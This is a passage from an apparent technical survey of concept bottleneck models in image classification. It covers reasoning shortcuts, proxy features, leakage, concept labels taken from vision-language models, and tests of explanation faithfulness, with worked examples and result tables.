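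In the paper's main example, a model must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can get every training pair right without learning to recognize the digits or add them. It can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answers of 0, 0 and 1 on the training pairs, but −1 on an even digit followed by an odd one, which is not a possible answer.

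When the model also learns the rule, the count of shortcuts covers pairs of a concept map and a rule, excluding those with the intended semantics. For a small version of the digit task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. The identifiability theorem still holds, so a count of zero guarantees both the right concepts and the right rule.

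The experiments agree with the theory. Results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect predictions. On digit sums, where no joint shortcut exists, a CBM trained without concept labels scored 0.98 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits. When it had to predict only whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 on the labels and 0.09 on the digits. A neuro-symbolic model given the correct rule from the start scored 0.99 on the labels and 0.43 on the digits, so supplying the rule helped but did not prevent shortcuts.

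They also trained a CBM without even–odd pairs. It scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on even–odd pairs. Every even–odd pair has an odd sum, so the model must have classified nearly all of these sums as even. Adding concept labels raised the score on the unseen pairs to 0.40. Training the inference layer on true concept values and their labels had no effect by itself, but combining this training with concept labels raised the score to 0.97. So a CBM with annotated concepts can still learn a wrong rule from them if its training data lack some combinations.

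### Removing shortcuts, or reporting them

For the car, we can count how many of the 27 maps survive each remedy.

| Requirement in addition to correct labels | Maps left |
|---|---|
| none | 27 |
| different situations get different reports | 6 |
| the same extractor also works for the ambulance | 4 |
| the "red light" score matches annotations | 4 |
| ambulance rule and "red light" annotations together | 1 |
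| both scores match annotations | 1 |

Developers can encourage the extractor to give different situations different concepts without any annotation. A reconstruction penalty trains a second network to redraw the input from the concepts, which is harder if several situations produce the same ones. The penalty rules out the merged map but not the swapped one. Contrastive learning trains the extractor to give altered copies of one image the same concepts and other images different ones. Entropy maximisation spreads the predictions evenly over all concept combinations.

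In practice these low-effort remedies have done little. Bortolotti and colleagues tried all three on the digit-parity task, separately and combined, and found no improvement in the concepts or the rule, though contrastive learning did stop the models from merging digits. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested remedies on digit sums, training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, with both digits even or both odd. The models read each digit separately, but they still scored 85 to 99% on the sums and less than 1% on the digits (also F1 scores). The best digit score with any single remedy was 54%, for one of the three kinds of model. Entropy maximisation and concept supervision together reached 88% and 99% on the digits for two kinds, but 42% for the third.

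Multi-task training, in which several rules share one extractor, did much better. On a small set of digit pairs, models that learned only addition got 0% on the digits, models that learned only multiplication got 38 to 78%, and models that learned both got at least 98%.

Whether two tasks are enough depends on the training examples. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues discuss a training set with just two pairs, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. The sums alone allow 60 ways to read the four digits. Training on the products as well leaves four, not just the intended one as according to the survey, because reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product, and the same goes for 2 and 3. A third task, such as saying which digit is larger, would rule out these swaps.

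Annotating the concepts is the most direct remedy. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tried it on photographs of real driving scenes, using 21 concepts. The model chooses among four actions, such as stopping and turning left. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with entropy maximisation | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
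| with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels improved concept prediction by 21 points but worsened action prediction by three. A developer who looked only at the actions would therefore have chosen the model with the worse concepts. The labels did not help with left turns, because the annotators had marked many of the relevant concepts as absent when they were present. In the worst case, annotators would also have to label every combination of concepts, since a flexible extractor can match the annotated combinations and get the rest wrong. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, published in September 2026, is part of a line of work on reducing this labelling by anchoring each concept to a few labelled examples.

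If no remedy is practical, a model can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. The bears method trains several extractors to fit the labels while disagreeing as much as possible about the concepts. One extractor may classify a lone pedestrian as a red light, while another classifies it correctly. Averaging their predictions then gives high uncertainty about both concepts, but not about "green light", which the rule determines. Five to ten extractors are usually enough. The shortcuts remain, but users know which part of the explanation to distrust, and annotators know which concepts to label first.

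An extractor that scores each concept independently can't express this kind of doubt. Scores of 0.5 for both "red light" and "pedestrian" imply a 25% chance of a clear road, so the car would stop with a probability of only 75%. Training on the label "stop" penalises that and pushes the model to become certain of at least one of the two concepts, whichever it happens to be. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that the model should instead divide its probability evenly among the combinations of concepts that the data can't distinguish.

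### Proxies in extractors trained on concept labels

A standard CBM is trained with concept labels for every photograph, so swapping red lights and pedestrians would increase its training loss. Its concept scores can still depend on the wrong part of the picture if that part predicts the concept.

In an early study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, for CBMs trained on the CUB bird photographs. For "wing pattern", the marked pixels covered the whole bird, under both joint and independent training. For "leg colour", three different saliency methods failed to mark the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues add that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck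 Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often had similar maps for the same photograph. A user who saw only one map might easily believe it showed the right evidence.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed the images instead of relying on maps, to test whether a score stays the same when only irrelevant parts change. Their simplest images contained up to eight shapes in fixed places, each a triangle or a square, independent of the others.

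In the harshest test, an algorithm searched for the change to the irrelevant pixels that would move a concept score the most. All the models had perfect concept accuracy, but their scores moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. Training the models to resist such changes did not bring the figure below 0.6.

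No camera would produce these altered images, and neural networks in general are sensitive to such changes. Raman and colleagues therefore also blacked out parts of ordinary images. A "tail colour" score should change when they hide the tail but not when they hide something else. The table shows the average change in the scores.

| Model and images | Named part hidden | Another concept's part hidden |
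|---|---|---|
| CBM, shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Concept embedding model, shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The two tests can give conflicting results. The seven-layer CBM had the worst possible result on the adversarial test with shapes, a score change of 1.0, but did well when parts were hidden. Irrelevant pixels could change its scores but normally didn't. The concept embedding model did better on the adversarial test, at 0.72, but hiding the right shape affected its scores about as much as hiding a different one.

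No model made that distinction on the bird images. With the tail blacked out, the CBM would still report its colour, presumably from the head and body. The labels encourage this because the majority vote gives even a hidden tail the colour typical of its species.

Raman and colleagues prove that such an extractor can be accurate without looking at the named part at all. Suppose *s* cues from other concepts each predict the concept with an error of at most *a*, and each cue is present in at least a fraction *b* of the images. If the cues occur independently, a predictor that uses only them has an error of at most

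*a* + (1 − *b*)ˢ.

Ten cues that are each 98% reliable and present in 30% of images give an error rate of 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.05. The corresponding accuracy of 95% is close to what CBMs reach on CUB. A model could therefore have high concept accuracy on this dataset even if its "tail colour" score never depends on the tail.

More varied training data reduce the problem. Raman and colleagues also compared images that share the true value of a concept and measured how much the concept's score could differ between them. The difference shrank as they included more of the possible concept combinations in training.

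Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using pictures of three playing cards, where the concepts were the cards. When they drew the cards at random from the full pack, most concepts had 70 to 80% of their positive saliency on the right card. They then used only six fixed hands. The two and the four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the model had no way to learn which card each label referred to. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but for most concepts the saliency was no longer on the right card. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was one of the exceptions.

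### How a proxy differs from leakage

The bird model's "black wing" score responds to oak leaves. Suppose that in its data every black-winged bird sits in an oak and no other bird does. If the score is always exactly 1 or 0, it equals the true concept value in every photograph. It then carries no information beyond that value, so leakage is zero, both for the label and for other concepts. But repainting the wing in a photograph would leave the score unchanged, while removing the leaves would lower it.

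The model with the perched tanagers has the opposite fault. Removing the branch lowers its "perched on a branch" score by 0.7, so the score does track perching, but it also carries an extra bit of information about the species. Rounding the scores would remove that bit but would not fix the problem with the oak leaves.

Some reasoning shortcuts show up as leakage between concepts. Under the swapped map, the car's "red light" score indicates whether there is a pedestrian, which the true value for "red light" does not. But the score adds no information about the label beyond the true concept values, which already determine whether the car should stop. A developer who measured only task leakage would therefore find none, even though the car mistakes pedestrians for red lights.

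## Concept labels borrowed from another model or dataset

Labelling CUB's attributes by hand took almost 3.7 million judgements, and few developers can pay for that many. The rest can learn each concept from another dataset that already has labels for it, or ask a vision-language model (VLM) whether the concept is present in their own photographs. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026), for example, uses a multimodal language model to name and label concepts found inside a trained network.

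Borrowed labels put a second perception module behind the extractor, and its mistakes are usually systematic. Suppose a VLM answers "yes" to "does this bird have a black wing?" whenever the wing looks dark, even if it is a red wing in shade. An extractor trained on these answers learns to detect dark wings. Its concept accuracy, measured against the VLM's answers, could be 100%, and it would still report a black wing for every summer tanager in the shade.

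### Learning a concept from other people's pictures

TCAV, the post-hoc method from 2018, uses pictures with and without stripes to find the direction for "striped" in a network's activations, the numbers the network computes from each picture. Multiplying a new picture's activations by this direction, called the concept activation vector, gives a score for "striped". A post-hoc CBM can train its inference layer on these scores.

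The example pictures that define a concept such as "striped" can come from any dataset, and the choice of dataset can change the explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier using two labelled picture collections, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the main concepts for an ice hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". A method that names individual neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. For example, it named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

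The explanations differ partly because some objects appear more often in one dataset than in the other. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and only the Pascal explanation for cornfields included "dog".

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the concept activation vectors for 32 concepts. The cosine similarity between the two versions of each vector averaged only 0.078 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because in an experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues, one set of learned directions had a similarity of 0.02 with the reference directions and still got 98% of the concept values right. A network can encode a concept such as stripes in many activations at once, so two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect it. They will disagree only on pictures where those activations no longer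 occur together.

### When the borrowed pictures look different

The concept itself can be the same in both datasets while the pictures differ, which statisticians call covariate shift. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known bound to this case. If *E*_aux is the average concept error on the borrowed dataset and *E*_task the error on the developer's own photographs, then

*E*_task ≤ *E*_aux + *d*/2 + Ω + λ.

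Here *d* measures how different the two sets of pictures are. Ω allows for the limited number of examples, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single set of concept directions could have on both datasets.

To estimate *d*, the developer trains a classifier to tell from the activations which dataset a picture belongs to. If its error rate is ε, then *d* is about 2(1 − 2ε). This ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than guessing (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it makes no errors. At *d* = 2, every concept prediction could be wrong without violating the bound. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing borrowed datasets than as a guarantee. Its advantage is that the developer can estimate *d* without concept labels for their own photographs.

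They tested this on Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures of 36 kinds of objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. When they learned the concepts from visually different pictures, such as abstract striped patterns, the concept directions were right 98% of the time on those pictures but only 77% on the objects. A newly trained inference layer still identified every object. When they replaced it with a layer that applies the correct rule for getting from true concepts to labels, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained layer had learned to compensate for scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

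Across pairs of datasets, the estimated *d* had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept error that the shift added. The correlation was above 0.85 in a similar test with CUB and Broden, a large collection of labelled pictures that includes ADE20k and Pascal. However, the CUB test took positive examples of a concept from one dataset and negative examples from the other, so a direction could separate the training examples by dataset rather than by concept. That would make the correlation stronger than in normal use.

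Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because they assume that a concept means the same in both datasets. Their own CUB test shows how hard this is to achieve. They paired "upperparts" in CUB with "body" in Broden, even though a bird's body also includes its belly. Measuring how similar the images look would not reveal this mismatch.

### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM can label the developer's own photographs, which removes the difference in pictures, but its labels may still differ from an expert's. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three VLMs with expert annotations. CLIP represents pictures and texts as vectors in the same space, so the similarity between a photograph and the words "black wing" can serve as a concept score. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever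 a phrase describes in a picture. LLaVa is a chatbot that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture.

The three datasets are CUB, CelebA, which has photographs of celebrities, and Shapes3d, which has computer-generated scenes with one coloured object. The table gives precision (the share of reported concepts that are present) and then recall (the share of present concepts that the VLM reports), both averaged over concepts.

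| | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVa | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The labels are worst for Shapes3d, which has the simplest concepts. About one in seven of its concept values is "present", so random labels would have a precision of about 0.14, and LLaVa did no better. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes look too unlike the VLMs' training pictures, and doubt that the models lack the concept of a colour.

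Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 on CUB is surprisingly high. The voted labels usually used for CUB match what annotators marked in each photograph only about 82% of the time, so the precision may partly reflect something other than how well the model detects what is visible in the photographs.

### What poor labels do to the concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the machine labels, using the experts' concept lists. On CelebA, where the models predicted the person's gender, all the machine-labelled models had an F1 score of at least 0.95, as good as the CBM trained on human labels.

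Their concepts were much worse. One measure, disentanglement, is 1 if each score carries information about a single concept and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. On CelebA, the CBM with human labels scored 0.74 and the others scored between 0.21 and 0.39. On Shapes3d, it scored 0.99 and the others scored 0.28 or less.

Whether machine-labelled models leak more than a CBM with human labels depends on the dataset. To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They train one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted scores, and average the second one's advantage over all lengths of the list. The result lies between 0 and 1. On CelebA, the CBM with human labels had a leakage of 0.41, one based on CLIP had 0.42, and the ones that learned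 from Grounding DINO and LLaVa had 0.92 and 0.99. On CUB, the CBM with human labels had a leakage of 0.10, and all the machine-labelled models had 0.02 or below. Leakage can also be low because the predicted scores carry little information, as on Shapes3d, where the model with Grounding DINO's labels had a leakage of 0.06 and an F1 score of only 0.52 on the task.

### How far a few hundred human labels go

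*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports both label quality and concept quality for models including the label-free CBM, which trains its extractor to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores. On Shapes3d, where the label is whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object, this model had an F1 score of 0.96 for the label and 0.57 for the concepts.

Their remedy combines CLIP with human labels for 340 pictures. CLIP turns every picture into a vector. For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts a new picture's value from the human labels of pictures with nearby vectors. The model relates two pictures in proportion to exp(−*r*²/2ρ²), where *r* is the distance between their vectors and the length ρ is learned from the data. A picture far from every labelled one gets an uncertain prediction, and the method uses this uncertainty to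 choose which concepts a person should label next.

The table gives F1 scores for the label and then the concepts. In the skin dataset, the concepts are seven types of lesion, and the label is whether the lesion is malignant.

| | Label-free CBM | CLIP with 340 human-labelled pictures | CBM with all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.96 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.99 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.77 |
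| CUB | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Skin lesions | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

An ordinary CBM trained on labels for only 340 pictures (0.71% of the training set on Shapes3d and 7% on CUB) reached a concept F1 of 0.77 on Shapes3d and 0.70 on CUB, so CLIP's vectors help. This suggests that CLIP represents the colours and shapes but is weak at matching pictures to the words for them. A few hundred labels can correct the matching without retraining CLIP, though they closed less of the gap on CelebA.

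The hybrid's concept probabilities were also much better calibrated. Its calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from how often the concept is present, was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the machine-labelled models.

### Which labelling errors the extractor learns

Random mistakes in concept labels partly cancel out over many photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues work out when a labeller's mistakes do no harm, for an extractor that computes each score from a weighted sum of activations. Training on borrowed labels ends when the remaining errors, the predictions minus the borrowed labels, no longer correlate with any activation. Otherwise, changing a weight would still reduce them. For the same weights to be the best ones for the true labels, the predictions minus the true labels must pass the same test. Subtracting one condition from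 the other leaves

E[(borrowed label − true label) × activation] = 0

for every concept and every activation, where E is the average over photographs. A VLM that reports a boat whenever it detects water violates this, because some activations respond to water. The extractor can reproduce the mistake, so it learns it.

For yes-or-no labels, the condition is stricter than necessary. If a quarter of the "black wing" labels are flipped at random, the errors depend on wing colour, because a black wing can only be mislabelled as not black and a red wing only as black. The best prediction is then 0.75 for an obviously black wing and 0.25 for an obviously red one, instead of 1 and 0. A cut-off of 0.5 still separates the wings correctly.

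The experiments on Elements show the difference. The last column again uses an inference layer that applies the correct rule for true concepts.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, trained layer | Label accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true labels, 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, another VLM in this test | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
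| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With Grounding DINO's labels, the extractor got 85% of the concept values right, yet the correct rule did hardly better than guessing among 36 kinds of object. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often fails to detect the concepts in these artificial pictures. Each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concept values are "absent". A detector can therefore get most values right even if it often misses the few concepts that are present, which the rule depends on.

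The paper proposes two measures for a labelling model: how large its errors are, and how strongly they correlate with the network's activations. The errors of all three VLMs correlated significantly with the activations on both CUB and Elements. However, the second measure is a doubtful way to rank the VLMs. The average correlation on Elements was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO would be the recommended labeller because its correlation is lowest. That fits its concept accuracy in the table but not the 4% in the last column. Both measures also require true concept labels for at least a sample, and the reason for using a VLM was to avoid needing them.

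### Right labels from meaningless concepts

Even random concept scores can lead to accurate labels, as described earlier, and a small example shows why. Suppose a network describes each bird by two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and outputs "scarlet tanager" when *a*₁ − *a*₂ is large. A developer mixes them at random into two scores and gives these names:

"black wing" = 2*a*₁ + *a*₂

"crest" = *a*₁ + *a*₂

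Twice the first score minus three times the second equals *a*₁ − *a*₂, so an inference layer with the weights 2 and −3 makes the same decisions as the original network. Its explanation is that a black wing is evidence for a scarlet tanager and a crest is evidence against one. A birder would expect this explanation, but neither score is related to wings or crests.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if a network's activations vary in only *m* independent directions and its final layer is linear, *m* random scores are enough to reproduce its output exactly. If the activations instead lie on a curved surface with *m* dimensions, the number of random scores needed to preserve the distances between them grows in proportion to *m* but only logarithmically with the number of activations. There is evidence that *m* is small for real networks.

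This explains why their random projections worked so well. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, label accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of random scores increased. Post-hoc CBMs with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random ones.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a closely related fault, the linearity problem. Many CBMs with VLM labels multiply the activations *f*(*x*) by one matrix to get the concept scores and then by another to get the label. But

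*W*₂(*W*₁ *f*(*x*)) = (*W*₂*W*₁) *f*(*x*),

so the two layers amount to a single linear classifier on the activations. With only three concepts, the bottleneck would still restrict what this classifier could be, because everything would have to pass through three numbers. With as many independent concept scores as activations, it imposes no restriction.

Such models, trained on photographs in 100 classes, reached more than 85% accuracy even when their vocabularies were unrelated to the pictures and consisted of random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations reached 91.3%.

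To fix this, they build the extractor from two linear layers with a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This keeps the extractor and the inference layer from merging into one matrix. To limit the loss of accuracy, they also train the inference layer to imitate the direct linear classifier. This model reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts and about 25 points less with an irrelevant vocabulary.

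That drop shows that the vocabulary now matters. But accuracy with meaningless concepts is still about 60%, where guessing would give 1%, so much information about the classes gets through. The extractors in the original CBMs were also nonlinear, and their scores leaked. Tapli and colleagues say that their models need further tests for leakage.

They also propose a way to check a vocabulary before training. For each picture, they take the 100 concepts that a VLM scores highest, convert the scores to probabilities, and compute the entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. The maximum for 100 concepts is 4.61.

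| Vocabulary | 100 everyday classes | Scenes | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| relevant concepts | 3.66 | 3.08 | 4.31 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| random strings | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The measure easily separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones for everyday pictures and scenes, but on CUB the attributes that people chose for birds score barely better than concepts from Roman law. It also measures how selective the VLM's scores are, not whether they are right, so a VLM that reliably mistook shaded wings for black ones could have very low entropy.

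### What label accuracy can show about concepts

Explanations are often built on the assumption that a model recognises the parts first and then the whole from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for individual concepts on a network's activations. For scenes, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes. A common method explained the class "bathroom" by the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, each of which was harder to detect than a bathroom. A model that detects bathrooms more reliably than toilets is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by their toilets alone.

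On CUB, the median normalised average precision was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The concept figure looks worse than it is because the score treats every concept as if it occurred in only one photograph in 200. At that frequency, a detector that finds 80% of black wings and raises a false alarm on 5% of other birds would have a precision of about 7%. The species were scored on the same scale, so the gap between the two medians still counts as evidence. Concepts can also be hard for people to recognise. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in a picture when shown a list of eight, and 57% when shown a list of 32.

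High label accuracy with a trained inference layer shows that the concept scores contain enough information to predict the label, but it shows little about what each score means. Comparing them with random scores does not resolve this, because the named scores may be excellent even when random ones predict the label equally well. On Elements, a model with perfect concepts and a model with CLIP's poor ones both labelled nearly every object correctly, so only checking the concepts directly can show how good they are.

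Low task accuracy can also have more than one cause. The model that used Grounding DINO's labels on Shapes3d failed at its task because its concept scores carried almost no information, but a model with a correct concept extractor would also fail if its list of concepts were too short.

Label accuracy is a better measure of the concepts when the inference layer cannot adapt to the extractor, for example because it applies a known rule or was trained on true concept values. In the test with abstract patterns, switching to such a layer was enough to lower accuracy from 100% to 21%. Label accuracy still does not show which concepts are wrong, and a long list of concepts can hide many mistakes, as it did on AwA2.

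## How faithfulness is measured, and what the measurements depend on

A model can predict labels accurately even when its concepts are meaningless, so researchers have developed tests of the explanation itself. Most of these tests rebuild the model's output from the explanation, delete or add a concept inside the model, or edit the input to change one concept.

### Rebuilding, deleting and editing

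In a rebuilding test, the tester writes a function, called a surrogate, that receives only the explanation, then checks whether its output matches the model's. In the toy model, the contributions 1.8, 2.4 and −0.2 add up to 4.0, the model's score for "scarlet tanager". An explanation that left out the black wing would give 1.6 and fail. But a surrogate that is a trained network can learn to produce the right output from poor concepts, just as trained inference layers learned to compensate for CLIP's bad labels.

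A deletion test changes the model's internal activations. If the black wing deserves the most credit, removing it should lower the tanager's score more than removing any other concept. The explanation fails if the score hardly moves. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define deletion for a concept whose score is a weighted sum of activations, *v*·*h*. They move the activations *h* the shortest distance that brings the score to zero:

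*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h* / *v*·*v*) *v*.

To add a concept, they take a tiny step in the direction that raises its score fastest and measure how the output responds.

Deleting one concept can change the score of another. Suppose a network has two activations, both equal to 1, and the concept scores are computed with weights (1, 0) for "black wing" and (0.6, 0.8) for "black tail". Deleting the wing concept changes the activations to (0, 1). The wing score falls to 0, but the tail score also falls, from 1.4 to 0.8, so an effect of the tail may be wrongly attributed to the wing. It's also possible that no real photograph produces the new activations, in which case the network's response to them is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

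In an input edit, the tester repaints the black wing red, or rewrites a sentence, and runs the model again. An explanation that cites the wing as a cause fails if the output stays the same, and one that omits the wing fails if the output changes. The result is misleading if the edit misses part of the wing or also changes the leaves.

### Rebuilding the output with a weighted sum

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) examined methods that explain a trained image classifier by finding concepts in its activations without human labels. Each method assigns a few concepts to every class and an importance to each concept. Nearly every method had come with its own faithfulness test, and nobody had compared the tests.

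They reject deletion tests for the reasons above. They add that other researchers have changed how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs in order to hide its reliance on undesirable features. They also find three flaws in two earlier rebuilding tests, which belong to the methods ICE and ConceptSHAP:

- Both surrogates first reconstruct the network's activations, and ConceptSHAP's trains a network with about a million parameters to do it. A person reading the explanation could not do the same in their head.
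- Neither surrogate uses the importances, although the user sees them.
- Both tests count errors for only one class per picture.

Their own test, SURF, has a surrogate with nothing to train. For class *i* it computes

output*ᵢ* = Σₖ αᵢₖ *p*ᵢₖ,

where *p*ᵢₖ is how strongly concept *k* is present and αᵢₖ is its importance. The last layer of a classifier has the same form, so a perfect explanation of that layer would reproduce its output exactly (apart from a constant). SURF does not work for earlier layers. It measures the average error in the logits of all classes, and also a probability error, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's class probabilities and the surrogate's. The probability error is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.

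To check the faithfulness measures, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose relative faithfulness they knew in advance. They started with the classifier's own weights as the perfect explanation, then randomized the importances, and finally randomized the concepts too. The table gives the probability error for a classifier of everyday objects.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's test | ICE's test | SURF |
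|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| random importances | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| random importances and concepts | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

ConceptSHAP's test rated the completely random explanation best, and ICE's test did not detect the random importances. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, though it gave the last two nearly the same score. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still chose the same class as the model for 97.5% of the pictures, so agreement on the top class is a very weak test.

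They then used SURF to compare seven methods, with five concepts per class. The last column is for a different model, which predicts facial attributes.

| Method | Probability error, objects | Same top class, objects (%) | Attribute accuracy, faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.93 | 0.2 | 50.7 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3 | 51.0 |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6 | 19.6 |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9 | 76.1 |
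| MCD | 0.43 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.2 | 81.9 |

The best method on objects, a sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On a third task, estimating people's ages, its explanations missed the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the concepts fit other pictures badly. Also, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the full output only by adding a leftover component, which has no interpretation and so can't be shown to the user.

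Some of the probability error may come from a difference in the scale of the logits. Suppose a model with 101 classes gives the right class a logit of 10 and the others 0, and a surrogate halves every logit. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the probability of the right class falls from 0.995 to 0.60, an error of 0.40. A user who only wants to know which concepts mattered most might not care about this error.

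SURF does not test what the concepts mean, which is a more serious limit. The perfect explanation in its sanity check consists of the classifier's weights, which have no names. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Kumar and Ahuja wrote that the notion of faithfulness does not extend to CBMs, because they are inherently explainable. A CBM with a linear inference layer would pass with no error, since that layer is already a weighted sum of concept scores. But the model whose "black wing" score responds to oak leaves would also pass, because a rebuilding test can confirm that the scores produced the label but cannot check what the scores respond to.

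### Tracing contributions through the whole network

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier in which each concept can be traced forwards to the label and back to the pixels. A sparse autoencoder inside the network passes on only its reconstruction of the activations, so the later layers have no other source of information. All classes share the same 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. In one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept from an early layer contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

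The other layers are B-cos layers, which multiply their input by a matrix that depends on that input. For any one picture, the whole network therefore reduces to a single matrix multiplication, and the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the design lost less than 3% accuracy.

Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, each one can differ from the effect of removing its concept. A simple B-cos unit multiplies a weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between its weights and its input. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and two inputs of 1, the unit outputs 1.39, of which the first input contributes 0.59. Removing that input lowers the output by 0.75, to 0.64. The drop is larger than the contribution because removing the input also changes the angle.

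Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran a deletion test too. When they removed concepts in order of contribution, the scores and the accuracy fell faster than with earlier measures of importance. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a handful of concepts contributed to every decision. Their measure still did better than the earlier ones when they left those concepts in place. This is good evidence that the contributions rank the concepts well, although deletion has the problems that Kumar and Ahuja describe.

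The paper checks whether a concept responds to similar things in different pictures by comparing the relevant image regions using features from another network, DINOv2. If DINOv2 represented shaded red wings and black wings alike, a concept that confused them would look consistent. The concepts start without names, so the paper also shows how to add them automatically with CLIP, using a basketball picture that the model classified as volleyball. CLIP's names included "balls" and "jerseys", but a concept that the researchers describe as limbs became "flexible" and one they describe as a person with a shirt became "rugby", although the numbers attached to these names would still be exact.

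### Training against concept errors and leakage together

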